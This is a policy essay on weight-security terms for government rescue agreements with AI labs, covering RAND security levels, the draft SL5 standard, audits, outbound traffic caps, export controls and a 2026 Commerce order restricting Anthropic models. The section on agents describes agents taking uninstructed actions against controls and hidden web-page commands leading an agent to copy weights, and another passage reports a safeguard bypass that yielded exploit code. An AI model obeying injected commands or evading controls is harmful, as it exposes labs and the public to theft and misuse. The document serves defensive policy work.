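In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) argued that before Congress finances or backstops AI developers, it should demand assurances that they can protect their technology. He did not set out what the assurances should contain. A promise to "protect the model weights" would be too vague, because defences that stop a ransomware gang may be useless against a foreign intelligence service. The agreement has to specify which attackers the lab must be able to stop.

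### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers found 38 ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report defines five security levels.

| Level | Attackers the defences should probably stop |
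| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

For an agreement about foreign theft, the step from SL3 to SL4 matters most because SL4 is the first level designed to stop a capable state. The draft standard for SL5 assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It claims only that the defences "could plausibly thwart" such an operation, and a court could hardly enforce a duty worded that way.

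### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. Security staff from frontier labs took part. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, which does not imply that either endorses the standard.

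The draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which federal agencies already use. For each control it selects, it repeats NIST's wording and adds instructions for AI labs. It includes only measures that take years to arrange, drawn from ten of the catalogue's twenty families of controls.

| Control family | Main additions for AI labs |
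| --- | --- |
| Access control | Two people approve sensitive operations on weights, and outside data waits in a separate area for screening |
| Configuration management | Only tested, signed code runs next to the weights |
| Identification and authentication | AI chips prove their identity and settings before they receive data |
| Physical protection | Interlocking doors, radio shielding and two authorised people present at all times |
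| Programme management | Monitoring of staff that increases with the sensitivity of their jobs |
| Personnel security | Five sensitivity levels, with regular rescreening |
| Acquisition | Security features written into chip contracts, and shielded racks |
| Supply chain | Inspection of hardware, protection against tampering and checks on suppliers |
| Communications protection | No outside network connections, and a hardware limit on outbound traffic |
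| System integrity | Chips refuse unsigned firmware and code |

The draft's building rules have no direct equivalent in NIST's catalogue. They adapt the intelligence agencies' standards for rooms that hold highly classified material. These rooms normally have no windows and allow no wireless devices. The usual rules for such rooms require protected cable routes only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft is stricter and requires them for all traffic that leaves the secure area from the most sensitive systems.

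Those systems are called weight enclaves. An enclave is a small, isolated part of the lab's network, in a single facility, with only the software needed to train, run or study the protected models. A larger network with no internet connection surrounds it. Researchers write and test code in the larger network, and only tested and signed code can enter the enclave.

The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Construction is slow, and chipmakers have to add security features before they finalise a chip's design. As of March 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host computer's processor to help isolate their memory, and the security guarantees for commercial chips did not cover physical attacks.

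The draft gives no estimate of what a lab would pay, and the only budget it mentions is the attacker's. SL5 could also slow a lab considerably. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Officials would need to estimate both the expense and the slowdown before writing SL5 into a rescue, because a lab that spent all its rescue money on shielded buildings could soon need more.

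### Where the labs stand

No company met SL3 in September 2024, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below it. The newspaper cited security assessments and two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack essay, also places frontier labs at roughly SL3.

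These accounts agree, but outsiders cannot check the assessments behind them. Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence because the company had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. The company also said it was investing in better protections and did not believe any leading developer had reached the level required.

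*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how labs have been adding protection against spies. OpenAI hired a veteran FBI agent to run corporate security and has closed off parts of its offices. Anthropic recruited from the intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff, and Meta put its most advanced AI team in a building that other employees cannot enter. These are sensible steps, but the companies could reverse them at any time, so an agreement could not rely on them.

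The companies' published commitments are not much firmer. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and report that a few jurisdictions are beginning to require some practices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve such documents against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores cover risk management in general, not just security, and measure what companies wrote rather than what they do. Many of the documents use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has met its commitments.

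California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company may therefore be safer from fines if its framework is vague. Lohn calls the security requirements in SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act generic and wants more specific federal rules.

### Terms an auditor can check

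The terms below are invented. Most of them adapt the SL5 draft or an existing mitigation agreement.

| Term | The lab's promise | The auditor's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register | Record every copy of the weights, with its location, purpose, creator and deletion date | Search storage for large files that are not on the register |
| Two-person approval | Make it impossible for one person to copy, move or decrypt weights | Try to do it with one approval |
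| Vetting | Screen people before they get access, and again on a schedule | Compare screening dates with the dates accounts opened |
| Outbound cap | Limit traffic leaving the enclave with hardware | Try to exceed the limit |
| Milestones | Finish named improvements by fixed dates | Inspect each one on its date |
| Incident reports | Report actual and suspected breaches within 24 hours of discovery | Stage a breach and time the report |

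These terms depend on which models the agreement covers. In the SL5 draft, the lab decides which of its models need protection. In a rescue, the government should set the threshold for protection, since a lab short of money could save a great deal by classifying its best model below it.

The register must also define a copy broadly. It should include the finished model, backups, versions saved during training, versions adapted for particular customers and compressed versions, which can be half the size of the original and nearly as good. The auditor should probably start with employees' own machines. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' hardware and laptops, though this was likely to become less common.

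Two-person approval can easily become a formality. The draft suggests splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone, and at least one of the two must hold the draft's highest sensitivity level. NIST's notes advise organisations to consider rotating the pairs to reduce collusion. An auditor could also check how long the second approval usually takes. If it nearly always arrives within five seconds, the second person is probably not reading the requests.

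For vetting, the draft requires every employee to complete a long disclosure form modelled on the one the government uses for security clearances. People in the two highest levels are also interviewed. Employees' obligations grow with each level, from reporting foreign contacts to notifying the lab about travel and accepting restrictions after they leave the job. Employees are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

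The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5, because a company cannot search intelligence files. It also leaves open whether privacy laws in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, would allow the monitoring it describes. A rescue agreement could help with the first problem by having a federal agency run the checks.

A reporting deadline is useful only if the lab notices the breach. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Nobody took weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the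 route had been open for several weeks. If the deadline ran from discovery, a lab could miss an intrusion for a month and still comply. To test detection directly, the agreement could require the lab to detect staged breaches within a set number of days.

### How a traffic cap works

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has a one-terabyte weight file. The time needed to copy the file out is its size divided by the speed of the connection.

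| Outbound speed | Time for one terabyte to leave |
| --- | --- |
| 125 megabytes a second, a fast office connection | About 2 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | About 12 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | About 116 days |
| 32 kilobytes a second | About a year |

A thief could copy the weights overnight at 125 megabytes a second, but at 100 kilobytes a second the lab would have almost four months to notice, and might have replaced the model before the copy was complete. The draft calls for hardware to enforce the cap on transfer speed, so that an intruder who controlled the software could not raise it. The cap is meant to work even if every other defence fails.

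Two details that a negotiator could miss would shorten the theft. If the thief first compressed each parameter to half a byte, it would take 58 days instead of 116. If the lab had ten sites, each with its own cap of 100 kilobytes a second, a thief inside all of them could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in under 12 days. The agreement should therefore cap the total rate across all sites.

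Monitoring makes the cap much stronger. If the lab can account for 95 percent of the traffic it allows, a thief hiding in the other 5 percent could send only 5 kilobytes a second and would need more than six years to copy the uncompressed file.

The right cap depends on the model's size and the threat, so the draft does not set a number. An agreement could instead contain a formula, such as a requirement that the smallest usable version of any covered model take at least 180 days to transfer out. For the compressed file in this example, that would mean about 32 kilobytes a second in total. The cap would change automatically as the lab trained larger models or found better ways to compress them.

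A thief with physical access could steal the weights without using the network, since a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The draft requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives, so the lab would regularly create drives that a thief would want. Each drive would need its own entry in the register, and its decryption key should travel separately.

The cap also does not protect ideas. A later RAND report explains that a lab can centralise its weights on secured servers, but its algorithmic insights exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A promise about weights would leave a foreign state free to learn how the lab trains its models, though the state would still have to pay for the training.

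### Weights that have to serve customers

The public cannot reach any part of the SL5 network. The draft's main use case is a lab close to automating its own AI research, where the most valuable work happens inside the company. A rescued lab would also need income from customers on the internet.

A lab with a successful product would need a cap on outgoing data so high that it gave little protection. Suppose each customer receives 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each, or 200 bytes a second. Under a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, the lab could serve only 500 customers at once. Serving 100,000 would take 20 megabytes a second, and at that speed someone could copy out the one-terabyte file in about 14 hours.

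The weights also have to be on many machines, often in several data centres and sometimes in buildings that another company owns. One approach is to keep them encrypted until a machine proves that it is approved hardware running approved software. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the company OPAQUE's version, the Weight Custody Manifest. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips, so it is too early for an agreement to depend on it.

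For now, it is more practical to treat released and unreleased models differently. Unreleased models would stay in an enclave with a strict cap. Released models would run on ordinary serving machines under weaker rules, which could include the register, two-person approval and an output channel that carries only replies to customers. It makes some sense to protect unreleased models more, since a foreign state that cannot try a model has a stronger reason to steal it, as Lohn argues about Mythos Preview.

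However, this arrangement would leave the lab's best commercial model at about SL3, and anyone who stole it could remove its safeguards. The agreement could reduce that risk by requiring the lab to delay a release if the model crossed a danger threshold before the serving machines were ready. The lab would lose revenue during the delay, and a government that owned shares in it would lose money too.

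Neither the register nor the cap would stop customers from using the answers they buy to distill a rival model, so an agreement would need separate duties to check customers and detect unusual use. Lohn notes that it is unclear whether existing American law prohibits such copying.

### Foreign staff

Many researchers at American AI labs were born abroad, and the access terms in existing mitigation agreements often depend on nationality. A 30-day notice rule like Marlink's might delay a large part of a lab's research team. Lohn argues that the United States should attract and keep foreign talent, and that its policies that repelled foreign researchers have helped China recruit them.

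Nationality is also an unreliable guide to who might steal weights. In its stock-market filing, which Constantin quotes, Anthropic warns that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more. A spy with a convincing American identity would pass a citizenship check. Anthropic also warns that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

The best reason to consider foreign ties is that a government can pressure employees by threatening relatives who live in its territory. But naturalised citizens can have such relatives too, and a foreign employee may have none. The agreement should therefore require employees to disclose these ties, whatever their citizenship. It should also give them a confidential way to report pressure without losing their jobs, because an engineer who expects to be dismissed for reporting a threat to her parents has a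 strong reason to keep quiet.

American law generally forbids employers to reject workers because of their citizenship status, but makes exceptions, including for restrictions that a government contract requires. A rescue agreement might count as such a contract, in which case a carelessly written sentence could allow or even require the lab to exclude much of its research staff.

The lab could avoid part of the problem if fewer people needed access to the weights. Researchers could send tested code into the enclave without ever working inside it, and a small group of custodians could handle the weights. This would work fairly well below SL5. But at full SL5, every computer connected to the protected network must be in a secure area, and only people with the highest sensitivity level can enter that area without a continuous escort. Read literally, these requirements would force ordinary researchers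 to either pass the strictest vetting or be escorted all day.

The draft still leaves open how to screen non-U.S. citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. Until that is resolved, an agreement could open government vetting to permanent residents and citizens of allied countries. The agreement should also set a deadline for each decision, because a researcher who waits nine months for an answer will probably take another job.

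### AI agents with access rights

A limit on how many employees can access the weights may not cover the lab's software agents, which can also open files, run code and use credentials.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for labs that train and test advanced AI, which they call "super intelligence" or SI. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists several that would fit a security agreement. Operators should give agents only the access their task requires, restrict them to an approved list of network destinations, and pay particular attention to ways of copying weights. Operators can also plant canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not.

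The guidance also defines an "SI control incident", which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An attacker's instructions still count as instructions. If an agent copied weights because a hacker had hidden a command in a web page, that would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident but not, in itself, a control incident. A rescue agreement should require the lab to report any unauthorised action by an agent near the weights, whatever caused it. Otherwise, the lab could spend the first days after a theft deciding which definition applied.

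That kind of hidden command also makes the category of "foreign person" less useful. An agent that reads outside text may act for whoever wrote it, so an attacker abroad could gain access without involving any foreign employee. The SL5 draft requires labs to screen all outside data for such attacks but says the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. The draft treats misaligned models as a form of insider threat, but this version contains no measures specifically for them.

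An agreement could require the following for each agent:

- its own account, with a named employee responsible for it;
- an expiry date, after which the lab must approve its access again;
- logs that the agent cannot change;
- no power to approve its own requests or anyone else's.

The last rule preserves two-person approval. Two agents built on the same model could make the same mistake or obey the same hidden command, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of two people. A human should also approve any change to an agent's permissions. This would slow down a lab that relied on agents for most of its engineering, but if the lab had isolated the weights properly, it would only slow work near them.

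### Promises for the years before SL5

A lab that promised SL5 on the day it received its rescue would be in breach the next morning. Everyone involved would know this, and they might start treating the rest of the agreement as aspirational too. Dated milestones let the lab promise only what it could do by each date. An invented schedule might look like this:

| Deadline | Milestone |
| --- | --- |
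| 30 days after signing | Register complete and weights removed from laptops |
| 90 days | Two-person approval working and all weight custodians vetted |
| 6 months | Unreleased models in an enclave with a measured outbound cap |
| 12 months | Outside testers find no gap below SL3 |
| 24 months | Outside testers find no gap below SL4 for unreleased models |
| End of 2029 | Lab able to move to SL5 within six months of a government request |

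The lab mostly controls the work needed to meet the early deadlines. The later deadlines depend on builders, chipmakers and research that may not succeed, so the agreement should divide the later work into smaller duties. For example, because a lab cannot promise that a secure chip will exist in 2029, it can instead promise to send its requirements to chipmakers by a certain date and include them in every new order.

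Government help could also shorten the schedule. According to the draft, only the government and its contractors can get the strongest class of network encryptors, which the National Security Agency certifies. A federal programme for trusted chip manufacturing has a similar restriction. If the rescue made the lab a government contractor, it might gain access to both. According to Gupta, Rosen told the Financial Times that the labs would also need classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

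Rosen also warned that stronger protection could slow the development of models. This is a serious objection in a rescue, because a lab that fell behind its competitors might fail again. The same report quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who thinks the labs could do much more and should be required to. Both may be right, since the early steps in the schedule are a much smaller burden than isolating the whole research network. Officials could ask for those steps immediately and reserve the more burdensome ones for models that cross a danger threshold.

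### Who could audit it

An accountant can check whether a register is complete on paper, but finding an unregistered copy or judging whether a chip isolates its memory takes people who understand both AI systems and how intelligence services break into them. Few people have this expertise, and Constantin's account shows that the labs are hiring from the same agencies that would otherwise supply the auditors.

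The methods are also immature. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what the field most needed. Permission rules for AI agents ranked third in importance, hardware protection for weights and other sensitive components while in use ranked fourth, and protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies ranked seventh. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells audits to labs and could profit from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for this bias. Because few firms are qualified to audit labs, many auditors will have worked for the labs they examine.

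The SL5 draft has the lab's own chief security officer or a site manager certify its secure facilities, and leaves open whether this provides meaningful assurance. It would not for a rescued lab, because managers who needed the building open quickly could overrule even an honest security officer.

CISA would be an obvious federal auditor, but Lohn describes it as understaffed after layoffs. The National Security Agency has the relevant skills, but its experts have other work, and a lab's foreign customers might object to its presence. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside the companies, as federal bank supervisors do. Under the proposal, NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence and intelligence agencies would agree on the hazard levels and safeguards.

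Resident examiners would suit a lab whose systems change every week. They could watch the enclave in normal operation, while specialists from the intelligence agencies visited to test it. The usual questions about a monitor's independence would still apply. The examiners would also be attractive targets for spies, because they would know where every copy of the weights was and which defences had failed. They should go through the same vetting as the lab's custodians, and their reports should be kept on a system as well protected as the register.

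### Fixed controls or required outcomes

Negotiators would have to choose between requiring specific defences, such as two-person approval and a data-transfer cap of 32 kilobytes a second, and requiring the lab to withstand a particular class of attacker while leaving the method to its engineers.

Fixed controls are easier to enforce because the auditor can check them, the lab knows what it has to buy, and a court can decide whether the lab complied. They also leave a company short of cash less room to choose the cheapest interpretation of its duty. When companies write their own terms, the commitments can be vague, as Stelling and colleagues found.

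But a lab can meet every requirement and still be insecure. Thiergart and colleagues describe how an attacker might combine several authorised operations in a sequence that leaks data, which current chips lack mechanisms to prevent. An auditor who checked the operations one at a time would find nothing wrong. Controls also become outdated, and the draft's requirements are expected to change as evidence comes in. A lab locked into version 0.1 might have to keep paying for a measure that later versions had dropped.

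Outcomes avoid that problem, but nobody can observe most of them, because a secret theft looks the same as no theft. The nearest substitute is a test in which a hired team tries to steal a decoy file the size of the real one. Such a test can prove that the defences are inadequate, but not that they would stop SL5's attacker, because 20 testers working for three months are a poor imitation of 1,000 spies working for years.

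The agreement should probably make the fixed controls the enforceable minimum and use the tests to improve them. Missing a control would breach the agreement, though the lab could replace a control with a better one if the monitoring agencies did not object. If the lab failed a test, it would only have to fix the weakness by a deadline, and the agencies could add a control. The lab would therefore have little reason to obstruct the testers, as long as hiding a failed test carried a heavier penalty than any weakness the test could reveal.

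## Limiting sales of weights and computing power to foreign buyers

A lab could meet every deadline in that schedule and still sell its best model abroad. No alarm would go off, because the people moving the file would have permission. Foreign deals also differ greatly in what the buyer receives, so one rule would not suit them all.

### Six ways to supply a foreign buyer

The legal column in this table gives the position in mid-2026. The last column is a proposal, not existing practice.

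| Form of supply | What leaves the lab's control | What US law requires | What an agreement would add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handing over the weights | The model itself, permanently | On paper, a licence for the most powerful closed models, which Commerce does not enforce | Written consent for each transfer |
| Hosting a copy abroad | Physical control of the building, and possibly the file | The same, plus licences for chips sent to some countries | Lab staff and lab-held keys on site |
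| Access over the internet | Answers, which a customer can use to train a rival model | Usually nothing, though Commerce required a licence from Anthropic in June 2026 | Customer checks and an agreed way to cut off access |
| Leasing computing power | Whatever the tenant trains | Little, if the chips stay where they are | Notice of large leases |
| Selling a stake | Votes, information or a board seat, depending on the deal | CFIUS review if the investor gains control or certain other rights | Notice of smaller stakes and of loans secured on the weights |
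| Publishing the weights | The model itself, to everyone | Nothing | The same consent as for a sale |

If a lab hosts its model on servers in a customer's country, that country's government can send police to seize the machines, even if the lab holds the encryption keys. On an invoice, this arrangement can look the same as internet access, since the customer sends questions and receives answers either way.

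A loan can have the same result as a sale. If a foreign bank lends a lab $500 million with the weights as collateral and the lab defaults, the bank can claim the weights without anyone having agreed to sell them. CFIUS normally does not review an ordinary loan until default is close, which is late to start negotiating. An agreement should treat both a pledge of the weights and a sale by a bankruptcy trustee as transfers.

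A lab whose agreement restricted only sales could still publish its weights online, which would give them to every foreign buyer for free. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once the weights are public. Managers might publish them to win users for a paid service, or to preserve the work if the company was closing. The simplest fix is to define "transfer" by who gains the ability to copy the weights, whether or not anyone pays.

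### The export rules for weights and chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, introduced a control on model weights in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export a model's weights if the developer kept them private and training had taken at least 10^26 calculations. BIS would presume against granting a licence for buyers outside a short list of allied countries. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad in facilities built around American AI chips, so a lab could not avoid it simply by moving training abroad.

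In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, but it never formally removed the text. According to a July 2026 analysis in the National Law Review, the control on weights was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS could resume enforcing it without notice. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as already rescinded, but Commerce's own regulatory plan suggests otherwise, because it promised a replacement by 30 September 2026 that would "formally rescind" the old framework.

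In mid-2026 a lab could therefore sell its weights to many foreign buyers with little risk of a penalty under that rule. That risk could rise or fall during a rescue, so an agreement should set its own limits rather than refer to "applicable export law".

BIS controls where chips go much more strictly than who uses them. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. A foreign company that could not buy a chip might still legally rent time on one. But in May 2025 BIS warned cloud providers that they may need a licence if they know a customer from China or another arms-embargoed country will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

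The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress in June 2026, would close the gap by letting BIS regulate remote use directly. Commerce has also tried to control tenants through conditions on chip sales. When it opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, it required nine certifications, including one under which cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them. This is a useful precedent for a lab agreement because the duty follows the hardware to a company that never dealt with the government.

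### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

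Then the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the passage from a copy that Bloomberg obtained. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

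Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, by which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, usually naming particular customers. One stopped Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. No previous letter had covered all foreigners.

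A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). Anthropic wrote that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost access to a product that the order still allowed them to use.

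The company and Commerce then held almost daily talks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a bipartisan group of House members asked Commerce whether other labs should expect the same treatment. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

Lutnick partly reversed the block on 26 June. He dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the passage quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Gold's *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* reported that Fable 5 stayed blocked. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if the government cared most about who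 the users were, since it had a list of Mythos customers and could not have one for Fable.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stopped more harmless requests.

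In return, according to Lutnick, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered officials early access to new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change, according to the letter quoted in Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

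This looks like a small, hurried mitigation agreement, in which Anthropic made promises in exchange for permission and Commerce kept a way to reopen the case. But the published accounts mention no deadlines, auditor or fixed penalty for breaking the promises. Anthropic also got much less certainty than a company gets from CFIUS, because Commerce can reopen the case even if Anthropic has kept every promise.

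### What Commerce did not disclose

Commerce published none of the letters. The wording of the first is public because Bloomberg obtained it, and parts of the later ones are public because reporters saw copies.

Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but gave no facts to support this. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It tested other models on the same tasks and reported that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could reproduce the demonstration that had caused concern. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though outsiders who had the Amazon report could check it.

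BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave Congress a partial explanation in July. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in Commerce, had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that the decision rested on its evaluation. S&P Global (2026) also reported him saying that other departments had not reviewed the order because the law did not require it. Nobody has published the evaluation. According to Anthropic, researchers from the same centre tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the original ones justified a worldwide ban.

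The cause is also in dispute. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists three explanations, which are the bypass, the administration's existing feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and a claim that the company had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecom company without White House permission. If the last is true, the order was a response to a foreign sale, and a notice rule would have dealt with it much earlier and with less disruption. There is not enough public evidence to choose between them.

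A rescue agreement could avoid much of this by setting out what happens when officials find a new danger. It might require them to give the lab a written reason, even if classified, and to begin with the customers who pose the greatest risk. The lab would have to be able to separate its users quickly. The June order failed as a targeted measure partly because Anthropic had no system for doing this and could not build one in 90 minutes. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. For most services, sorting customers by organisation and country, as Lutnick did in his second letter, would be more practical.

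### Whether access counts as an export

Commerce's authority for the order is doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and on a regulation about exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order was Commerce's first to treat an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Treating remote access as an export was also new.

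The main legal argument against Commerce is that using Fable 5 does not "release" controlled technology. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if it releases the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but never the weights, design or code. BIS itself said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

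Commerce could reply that customers can distill a model from its answers, so access amounts to gradually releasing it. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on this because export rules let companies give foreigners in the United States the finished, machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also mentions law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that some individual answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build a controlled item. That theory would be easier to defend, but Lutnick's order named the models, not particular answers.

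Sending weights to a foreign buyer is much more clearly an export, since the buyer receives the technology itself. The law is least certain about access to models over the internet and leased computing power, which are also what a lab can sell most easily. A security agreement is useful for these sales because a company can promise to limit things that the government may have no power to forbid. Officials would then have to show only that the lab broke its promise, without first proving that the sale was an export.

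### Draft terms

These terms are invented, but they borrow the notice and consent rules of the Marcatel letter, the approved list from the second Anthropic letter, and the cloud companies' duties from the H200 rule.

1. The lab gives the monitoring agencies 45 days' notice before it transfers covered weights to a foreign buyer, or leases more than a set amount of computing power to one.
2. A transfer of weights needs written consent. A lease needs only non-objection.
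3. A buyer is foreign if it has its headquarters abroad, or if a foreign company or government controls it, wherever it registered the subsidiary that signs the contract.
4. Cloud companies that serve the lab's models accept the same limits in their contracts, keep the weights in named locations and can cut off a customer within 24 hours.
5. A buyer may not resell access, pass it to an affiliate or use the answers to train a competing model without the agencies' consent.
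6. Publishing the weights, pledging them to a lender or selling them in bankruptcy counts as a transfer.

Leases get the looser rule because the government can still order the lab to end one that an overworked official missed.

The cloud term is the hardest to obtain. Anthropic sells Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and a lab's promise to the government does not bind those companies. A rescued lab would be a small customer asking much larger companies to change their contracts. It might have to wait until each contract came up for renewal, while the government pressed the cloud companies itself.

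Buyer categories would save officials from examining every deal:

| Form of supply | Buyers from allied countries | Buyers from most other countries | Buyers from adversary countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | Allowed, with quarterly totals | Allowed, with identity checks | Barred |
| Large compute lease | Notice only | Non-objection | Barred |
| Copy hosted abroad by the lab | Consent | Consent | Barred |
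| Weights handed over | Consent | Barred | Barred |

For countries in the second column, a notice requirement would replace the general rule on leases. Which countries count as allies would be contentious, and the administration might change its mind about a country during the agreement. The agencies should be able to move a country between columns for new deals, while contracts they have already approved continue for a fixed period.

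The bar on leasing to adversary countries would be stricter than the law for chipmakers. Commerce now lets Nvidia apply to sell H200 chips to China, so a Chinese company might be able to buy the hardware but not rent it from the rescued lab. The lab would then lose business, perhaps without limiting the buyer at all. Officials could reasonably drop this restriction from the table if they saw no extra danger in a lease. Leasing is in some ways safer than selling, because the lab keeps the chips and can monitor how the tenant uses them.

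### A Gulf fund asks for its own copy

Suppose a state investment fund in the Gulf offers a rescued lab $800 million a year for three years for the right to host the lab's best released model in a data centre the fund owns. The fund wants to resell access to ministries and companies across the region. It would pay $500 million a year to use the same model over the internet, so it values having its own copy at $300 million a year.

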